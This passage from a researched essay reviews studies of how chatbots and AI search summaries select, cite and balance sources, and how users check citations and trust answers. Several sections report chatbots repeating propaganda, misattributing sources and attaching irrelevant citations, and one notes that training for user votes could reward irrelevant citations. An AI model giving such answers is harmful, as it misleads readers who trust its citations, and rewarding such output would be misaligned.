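If a model's probability for answer A rises from 50% to 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences may often lead to the right answer, but they give an official version an advantage before the model has considered any evidence. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be captured by outside interests, and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official version.

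Repetition could reverse the models' preference for the government over a social media user. When one social media user's table appeared twice and the government's version once, all 13 models came to favour the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 points. When two users supported a claim but the table appeared only once, the shift averaged about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

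Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining a small model and giving it an instruction about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first, so stronger chatbots may be less affected.

The same news agency report can appear on dozens of websites, and propagandists deliberately copy their own stories from site to site. In 2026, NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot repeated a false claim and cited AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

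Live search seems to have made chatbots more exposed to such material at first. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the chatbots began searching the web and went from declining 31% of questions to declining none. Part of the increase comes from answering more questions, but the false share of the answers they gave also rose, from about 26% to 35%.

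Chatbots did better in a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the six chatbots challenged false stories more often than the four search engines did, and that all six caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries that some search engines place above their results. The questions differ from those in NewsGuard's earlier tests, so the results don't measure how much chatbots have improved.

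### What reaches the summary

A chatbot can cite a page that contributes almost nothing to its answer. To measure this, Huang and colleagues split answers into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how strongly each cited page supported them. They compared each page's score with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer.

In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below that average, and Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it. The list of sources can therefore look more varied than the text. Pages with negative wording scored 13.8 points below average in AI Overviews, but negative wording had no significant effect in GPT-4o mini. This finding is about the tone of the page, so it doesn't show that the summaries leave out evidence against the user's view.

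Some of these gaps may come from the scoring. Each page got credit for its best-matching passage, so long pages had more chances to match. When Huang and colleagues averaged across passages instead, the apparent bias against short pages almost disappeared. The scoring could also put forum pages at a disadvantage if the software extracted little text from them. The scores also can't show whether an underused page deserved more space or merely repeated the others.

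Searching also changed how certain the answers sounded. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by 40%, from 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's words without search to 1.5% with it. In AI Overviews, which use a different company's model, the figure was 1.0%. Huang and colleagues say that search removes hedging but preserves confident language. The contrast in their figures is smaller, because words such as "always" and "never" also fell, by about 30% and 50%.

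Less hedging may be justified when a system has looked up the answer. It would be a problem if the evidence on the pages was uncertain, for instance because studies of coffee disagree, but the comparison between systems doesn't show how often that happened.

### Whether the cited source supports the answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how chatbots answer news questions, including whether their sources support what they say. Across 18 countries and 14 languages, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025.

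The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would have been about 18%.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a Radio France comedy segment as news. It attributed its answer to Radio France, but the link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

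The 31% also includes answers with no sources at all, so it isn't purely a measure of unfaithful citations. The questions may have added to the sourcing problems, because each included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. A chatbot that couldn't find any might have attributed its answer to that broadcaster anyway. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work.

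The criterion most relevant to narrowing was context, which covered whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and relevant perspectives. Significant problems with context appeared in 14% of answers. Significant sourcing problems were more than twice as common, but an answer with poor sourcing can still describe a dispute fairly.

In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of chatbot answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in a later one. The EBU was still using its 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

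In a newer study, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures must therefore have involved bias or source selection, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many involved each.

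## Whether users check citations and what citations do to trust

Citations could help readers in three ways. Readers could check an answer against its sources. They could trust well-sourced answers more than badly sourced ones, even without opening the sources. Or they could follow a link, keep reading, and find views that the chatbot left out. Readers rarely check sources, but checking seems to work when they do. The evidence on trust is mixed, and there is very little evidence of wider reading.

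### How often people open sources

The best data on ordinary behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March of that year, 900 American adults let an app record their browsing. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their searches.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
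| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and some questions, such as when the clocks change, can be answered without opening another page. The 1% is also slightly too low, because Pew Research Center collected at most three links from each summary and could not count clicks on others. The true figure is probably still very small.

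*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages, apparently from the same data, so it doesn't confirm them independently. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of adults said they read the summaries, ranging from 72% of those under 30 to 38% of those 65 and over. The survey did not update the click figures.

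Chatbot users seem to check more often, at least when they know they are in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

Changing how citations are laid out doesn't seem to make people open many more sources. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared sources shown in pop-up cards, a collapsible list, a sidebar and a footer. The layout affected how people browsed the citations, but in every version they opened fewer than one full source per round on average.

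### Whether checking exposes wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help people reject an AI's mistakes. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of the questions wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three real web pages, both, or neither.

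| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links cut participants' agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when Theta gave no explanation, and from 82.8% to 76.9% when it gave one. The second, smaller drop is more relevant to everyday use because chatbots nearly always explain their answers. Participants did badly overall partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

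People opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they could, but 189 of the 308 never opened any and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. Some of that difference may arise because people who check links differ from those who don't. Most people who opened a link in these cases still got the answer wrong, perhaps because they chose the least useful of the three pages or skimmed what they opened.

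Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta's answer came without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although about two thirds of these participants still gave the wrong answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could have noticed a problem without checking a source. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, yet it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. But the two sets of answers were to different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

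Checking worked much better when the source was easy to use. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. The answer to each question was in one of three short YouTube videos on the same screen. Some participants had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that had processed them. For one group, the assistant answered accurately for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third.

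In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of answers right. Those who had watched it scored just 5 to 9 percentage points lower than viewers without an assistant. Yet people skipped the relevant part for 45% of answers about videos under a minute and 60% of answers about longer ones. Their confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 on average, even after the assistant began to mislead them.

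Skipping the video was reasonable because, with the accurate assistant, people who skipped it saved time and scored only 5 to 8 points lower than people who watched. Participants got no signal when the assistant changed. The experiment is close to a best case for checking, because participants knew that one of three videos contained the answer, whereas a chatbot's citation may lead to a 40-page report.

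### Whether citations make trust more accurate

Readers who don't open sources could still benefit from them if good citations raised trust and bad ones lowered it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 Americans. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically clear effect.

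For seven of the answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, which could be chance. They conclude that links build trust even when invented or broken. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they replaced only one link in each answer, and a reader who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong.

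In its answer about how governments fight inflation, Google itself mistakenly included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in that answer too. They had no significant effect on trust in the answers on six of the nine topics, including four of the five policy debates, so citations may have little effect on how people judge answers to questions they already have an opinion on.

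A visible warning had a larger effect on trust than links did. When Li and Aral highlighted statements that web pages seemed to contradict or did not support, trust fell by 0.16 points. Readers could see the highlighting without opening anything. But the researchers measured trust in the whole answer, so it is unclear whether people doubted only the highlighted statements.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, all the citations were irrelevant because they came from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but irrelevant ones raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

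Some readers evidently noticed the difference, although they checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, by hovering over a number to see the web address. When people checked irrelevant citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Citations seem to stop raising trust once a reader sees that they are irrelevant, though this comparison rests on few answers. Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations trusted the answer less, either because of what they saw or because they were already suspicious.

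In this experiment, the researchers added even the relevant citations after GPT-4 had written its answers, by searching Google for pages that matched each one. Citations can therefore raise trust in an answer that wasn't based on them.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, examined what people prefer when they ask their own questions. They added a search section to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. They estimated the effect of citations with a model of the form

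log odds that answer A wins = difference in the models' general strength + β × difference in citations

β measures how strongly the standardised difference in citations is associated with winning, and a β of 0 would mean no association. For the number of citations, β was 0.21.

For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. One extra unit of supporting citations, on the standardised scale, was associated with 34% higher odds of winning (β = 0.29), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations with 31% higher odds (β = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

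These are correlations, and voters also preferred longer answers and models that retrieved more material. The "irrelevant" category was also broad, including pages on related subjects and claims that went slightly beyond their source. Still, training a chatbot to win these votes could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones.

Search can improve answers even when users see no citations. Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the general section of the site. Users voted about evenly overall but preferred the version with search for factual questions. Retrieval may therefore help mainly by improving the text of the answer, which users read whether or not they check citations.

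### Whether links lead to wider reading

A reader who clicks through might find arguments that the summary omitted. But the links in Google's summaries lead to much the same kinds of site as its ordinary results. In Pew Research Center's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, and news sites made up 5% of each. The click figures also don't show whether people opened pages that agreed with their views.

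In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, adding references did not change what participants asked next. Another experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), compared four ways of showing sources with an interface that showed none. Of the four, only a sidebar of sources increased people's agreement with the claims they were researching. Prominent sources may make a chatbot's answer more persuasive without leading anyone to read further.

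Gholami and colleagues' browsing records, in which people visited more websites after taking up chatbots, can't show that citations were the reason.

### Sources from the other political side

A chatbot can also show people opposing sources they wouldn't look for. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed them to express left-wing and right-wing principles, respectively. Citations appeared as blue or red badges, and hovering over one showed the article's title, date and summary.

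In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it to check all eight headlines.

| Average change in trust, on a five-point scale | Both chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
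| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Given a choice, most people picked the chatbot closer to their own politics, a pattern called selective exposure. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

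When people had to use both, however, the chatbot's politics made little difference. Trust in false headlines fell about as much whichever side the chatbot seemed to be on. The main exception was that trust in true headlines politically distant from the participant rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant than when it seemed moderate. People may avoid sources from the other side when they can choose, but still accept what those sources report.

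The two chatbots differed less than their outlets suggest. He and colleagues told both to include fact-checking sources such as Snopes where possible, and both gave the right verdict on most headlines. The experiments therefore show that people accept a correct fact-check from a chatbot with opposing politics, but not whether they would accept its opinions on abortion or taxes. They also can't show whether anyone read the cited articles, because the outcome measured was trust in headlines.

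The wrong verdicts are more worrying, because when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about a point, roughly as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Nearly all the answers included citations, which the badges made unusually easy to inspect. The right-leaning chatbot rated fewer of the true headlines as true (80 to 86%, against 88 to 91% for the left-leaning one), so people who choose a chatbot by its politics may see different numbers of errors.

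### What a few careful readers can do

Defenders of citations can reply that not everyone has to check. Few people read a company's accounts, but those who do can expose a fraud for everyone else. Suppose that 1% of readers open a source, as in Pew Research Center's data, and that 37% of them notice a mistake, which is the share who answered correctly after opening a link when Theta was wrong. If *n* people read the same answer, then

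chance that someone notices = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.37)ⁿ

With 800 readers, the chance is about 95%. The 37% is an overestimate, because some of those people would have answered correctly anyway, but a popular answer can have far more than 800 readers.

Citations have already exposed errors in this way, such as Gemini's false attribution to Radio France and Copilot's reliance on a propaganda site for a claim about Taiwan. Without sources, readers have little basis for judging an answer. A participant in a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer."

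This is a good reason to keep citations, but it protects chatbot users less than it protects readers of a newspaper or an encyclopedia. A chatbot writes a new answer for each conversation, so a particular mistake may have only one reader. Someone who spots it usually has no way to warn the next person who asks. Auditors can help by asking the same questions many times and publishing the results, and developers could publish the errors that users report.

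Opening the links also can't reveal what a chatbot left out, even if every cited source supports the answer.

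## Answers that set out several sides

Chatbots could mention more arguments in their answers, since users can't recover an omitted argument by checking sources. Leung and Urminsky tested this approach after trying a simpler remedy, getting users to look further themselves.

### Asking users to look further

In Study 6, 130 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and searched Google using a term they chose. Half of them then searched again. The second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 among people who searched twice and 0.58 among those who searched once, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. People who don't notice that their first search was slanted will probably slant the next one too.

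Leung and Urminsky had a better result in Study 7, where they told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. They asked some participants before the search how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term, and asked the rest only after they had rated their beliefs. The benefits group ended up more favourable to caffeine than the risks group, by 1.67 points among people asked afterwards and 0.87 points among people asked beforehand.

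Imagining the opposite search therefore halved the effect, even though participants didn't have to read an opposing page. But the opposite of "caffeine health benefits" is obvious, especially to someone who has just been given the phrase. People who type their own long questions may not see that those questions have opposites, and outside an experiment nobody reminds them to look.

### Broadening what users see

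Leung and Urminsky then tested changes to the tool rather than interventions with its users. In Study 8a, 333 people typed their own search terms about caffeine into a custom search engine, which secretly showed some of them results for a different term. Those who saw results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" held beliefs between those of people who saw only benefits and people who saw only risks. Three more experiments compared an ordinary tool with a broader one.

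| Study | People | What the broader tool showed | Average belief, ordinary tool | Average belief, broader tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b: age and thinking ability | 770 | Search results for both positive and negative views of ageing | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a: caffeine | 193 | Results for the user's term, alternating with results for risks and benefits | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b: age and thinking ability | 793 | A chatbot's balanced answer | 3.40 | 3.98 |

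Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking changes with age. Study 9b is the most relevant here. Both versions of its chatbot ran on ChatGPT, answered the user's own question and had a limit of about 250 words. One was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, in bullet points, and the other to give a balanced viewpoint with pros and cons and several perspectives. Beliefs differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups of users, who rated their versions as similarly useful and relevant.

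One balanced answer can evidently change what people believe, and people don't seem to mind getting one. Leung and Urminsky point out that a chatbot's instructions are also much easier to change than a search engine's ranking. In their earlier study, the caveats in ChatGPT's answers didn't stop readers' beliefs from diverging, so adding a one-sentence caveat is probably not enough.

But the broader chatbot moved the average belief in one direction, which isn't the same as bringing people with opposite beliefs closer together. The experiment also didn't measure whether the new beliefs were more accurate, or whether readers became curious enough to ask about the other side later. Participants rated their beliefs right after reading a single answer. The topic was fairly calm. The researchers chose it because critics were then questioning President Biden's age, but left out his name so that participants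 wouldn't react as partisans.

In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. This is weak evidence that people would use it, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment picked the agreeable chatbot when given a free choice. Making balanced answers the default would reach people who never ask for them.

### What developers ask for

The two developers that have published most about balance, OpenAI and Anthropic, both make it a default. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The first version included the instructions "assume an objective point of view" and "don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). These can conflict, since the balanced chatbot in Study 9b changed people's minds without arguing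 for any side.

According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a later version of the Model Spec kept the rule about objectivity and added one about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are user-level rules, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the document. A user can therefore ask for only the case for a carbon tax. That is reasonable for a debating student, but a slanted question may also produce a one-sided answer for someone who didn't mean to ask for one.

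OpenAI's test of political bias, described earlier, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a legitimate dispute more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

Uneven coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias in OpenAI's evaluation of its models. A grader scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. The company's own examples of objective answers also scored above 0, so small differences near the bottom of the scale mean little.

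*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Anthropic's rules for how Claude handles political questions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, keep its opinions to itself unless asked, and describe each side in terms that side would accept. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic includes these rules in the instructions Claude receives at the start of every conversation on Anthropic's website and app, and rewards behaviour that matches them in training. One trait it has trained for is a belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A chatbot with that trait may tell a user about the other side, but it shouldn't press her to reconsider.

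### Even treatment of two users

Anthropic tests balance with pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful and thorough, and whether each acknowledged the other side.

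| Model | Even-handedness | Responses acknowledging the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic's newer models still score near the top of the scale for even-handedness. *Election safeguards update* reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

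A high score for even-handedness is weak evidence of whether a chatbot narrows its users' perspectives, because the test compares the answers two different users would get. A chatbot could score well by writing equally strong one-sided essays for a Democrat and a Republican, each of whom would read only their own side. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for even-handedness and was also one of the two models least likely to acknowledge the other side.

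The right-hand column is closer to what matters for an individual reader. Many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes, where a counterargument would be out of place, so the figures would probably be higher for ordinary questions. The models also ran under different conditions, since GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions and the others did.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, which eases the worry about using a Claude model as the grader. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one of them sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

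### How much of the range one answer covers

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a single response "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote down their own view and voted on whether they agreed with other people's. They also read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. A program grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if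 the people who hold it give the answer an average of at least 4. The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The question on gun control produced six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, stricter laws and a mixed position, so its coverage was 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The other seven models covered none. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position, so o4-mini's weighted score was 0.66.

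Average coverage across all the questions ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The best answers from all eight models together would have covered only 0.69. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later estimated scores for three newer models on the 15 most political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. The estimates were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, all below o4-mini's 0.36. The predictions were off by as much as 0.10 for one of the original models, but they provide no evidence that newer models cover more.

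These scores probably make chatbots look narrower than they are. About 60 people answered each question, and the program split them into as many as 19 groups, so some "viewpoints" belonged to only one or two people. GPT-4.1's answer on whether to fire government workers covered only 4 of 19 viewpoints, but 68% of participants held one of those four. An answer of readable length could hardly cover all 19 well.

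The rating question also puts balanced answers at a disadvantage. A gun owner who reads a fair summary of both sides may feel that half of it doesn't represent him and give it a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark that measures instead whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective matching the person's own. This seems a better test of breadth, but its scores aren't comparable with the original benchmark's.

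Covering more viewpoints may conflict with appearing neutral. Across seven models, those that people had judged less politically slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). An answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out what people disagree about. But with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

Other measures are still scarce. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found only four on Overton pluralism that met their criteria. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke the viewpoints in about 1,200 Reddit discussions into separate claims and found that models covered fewer of these claims once the user had revealed a belief. If this finding holds, the people most at risk of hearing only their own side also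 get the narrowest answers. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and a reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores match what people would recognise as breadth.

Answers that each cover more viewpoints can also be more alike from one reader to the next. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined why models' answers vary less after developers train them as assistants. They found that much of the variety had moved inside the answers, which became longer and combined points previously spread across separate answers to the same question. This reduces the narrowing of each user's perspective, but not necessarily homogenisation across users.

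### When balance misleads

The main objection to setting out several sides is false balance. Giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one suggests that the evidence is evenly divided.

In the earlier coffee example, four facts supported the user's belief and six equally strong ones opposed it, so hearing all ten lowered her confidence from 60% to 27%. A chatbot that aims for equal numbers might give her four on each side:

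new odds = 1.5 × 2⁴ ÷ 2⁴ = 1.5

She is still 60% sure. This is much better than the 96% she would reach after hearing only the four facts on her side, but the evidence as a whole points the other way and would have lowered her confidence.

Broadening can do more harm on some questions, and Leung and Urminsky give the example of where Barack Obama was born. There is so much misinformation about this that broader results would dilute the falsehood for people who had searched for it but introduce it to people who hadn't. They also see no benefit in broadening plain factual searches, such as one for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. Telling a model to look for opposing evidence carries a similar risk, and in Xiao and Yu's tests it made one model less accurate.

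Measures of coverage can reward false balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second criterion could count a popular mistake as reasonable, so they guard against this by choosing questions about values that nobody could settle by looking up a fact. Wu and Bodhwani likewise argue that a model needs to cover views that people hold and can defend, and that producing many different answers doesn't prove that people hold those views or can defend them.

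Defenders of balance reply that a chatbot should state settled facts plainly and set out several sides only where people disagree about values. Both developers have similar rules. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy on every topic, and OpenAI penalises uneven coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This approach works well for purely factual questions, such as where Obama was born, and for questions about values, such as whether to allow assisted dying. It is harder to apply to the many political questions that involve disagreement about both facts and values.

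### A question about facts and values

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found four viewpoints on one of the benchmark's questions, about carbon emissions. About 80% of participants favoured regulation, and o4-mini's answer represented only their viewpoint. Four other models' answers each represented only a viewpoint held by about 5% of participants, or roughly three people. For Llama 4 Maverick, this was a wish to balance emissions cuts against the economy. All five answers got the same coverage score of 0.25. The scores weighted by number of supporters were 0.80 for o4-mini and 0.05 for the others, but they don't measure the evidence for a viewpoint.

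Separating facts from values helps with part of the question. Scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and most of the chatbots in Timoneda's audit told sceptics so. How much people should give up now to protect those alive in 2100 is a question of values. A good answer can say plainly that people are causing the warming and still describe several positions on how much to give up. To do that, a chatbot has to apply Anthropic's test of consensus to each claim separately. If it applied the test to climate policy as a whole, it might present the cause of warming as a matter of opinion.

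Much of the dispute over a carbon tax is about unsettled factual questions, such as what it would cost a typical household. Economists' estimates of that cost vary with their assumptions. An answer that gives the range of estimates and explains why they differ would tell the reader more than two opposing paragraphs.

Values also influence which facts an answer includes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that an answer on climate policy may emphasise economic efficiency and leave out arguments about justice. Even if every figure in it were correct, a reader concerned mainly with who bears the cost would find little of use.

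The hardest case is a political position that rests on a factual mistake. Someone who opposes regulation because he thinks warming is a hoax is unlikely to feel represented by an accurate answer. The chatbot could report that some people hold this view and explain why the evidence is against it, which would at least tell other readers what their opponents believe. He might still give the answer a 1. The benchmark would count his viewpoint as missing, so a chatbot might have to mislead people to get a perfect score on questions like this.

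## Chatbots that argue against the user or speak for opponents

A chatbot can argue for a view the user doesn't hold, instead of listing several views in one answer. Researchers have tested chatbots that contradict the user, speak as a member of the opposing party, or make the user defend a position. Many of these conversations changed what people thought or felt. Apart from reductions in belief in conspiracy theories, most of the changes that researchers followed up faded within weeks.

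### Arguing against the user

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. A chatbot running GPT-3.5 either disagreed with whatever the student argued, agreed with it, or gave one argument for each side. Of the students with the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their answer, for example from "agree" to "not sure". The figures were 33% with the agreeing chatbot and 31% with the balanced one.

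Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing chatbot and 5.49 for the balanced one. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had also noticed the bias of a chatbot that opposed their views. Some of the students' distrust arose because the opposing chatbot was designed to contradict whatever they said. It therefore switched sides when a student did, and two students complained that its position was inconsistent.

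Each group had fewer than 30 students, and the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots could be due to chance. A third of students changed their answer even after a chatbot had only agreed with them, so many students probably had no firm opinion to begin with.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people who believe them are usually sure they're right. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections of misinformation usually reduce it.

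In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers tried to find out why. They had GPT-4 hold different versions of the conversation with 1,290 believers and measured their belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Chatbot argues with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
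| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers say beforehand that the chatbot will try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

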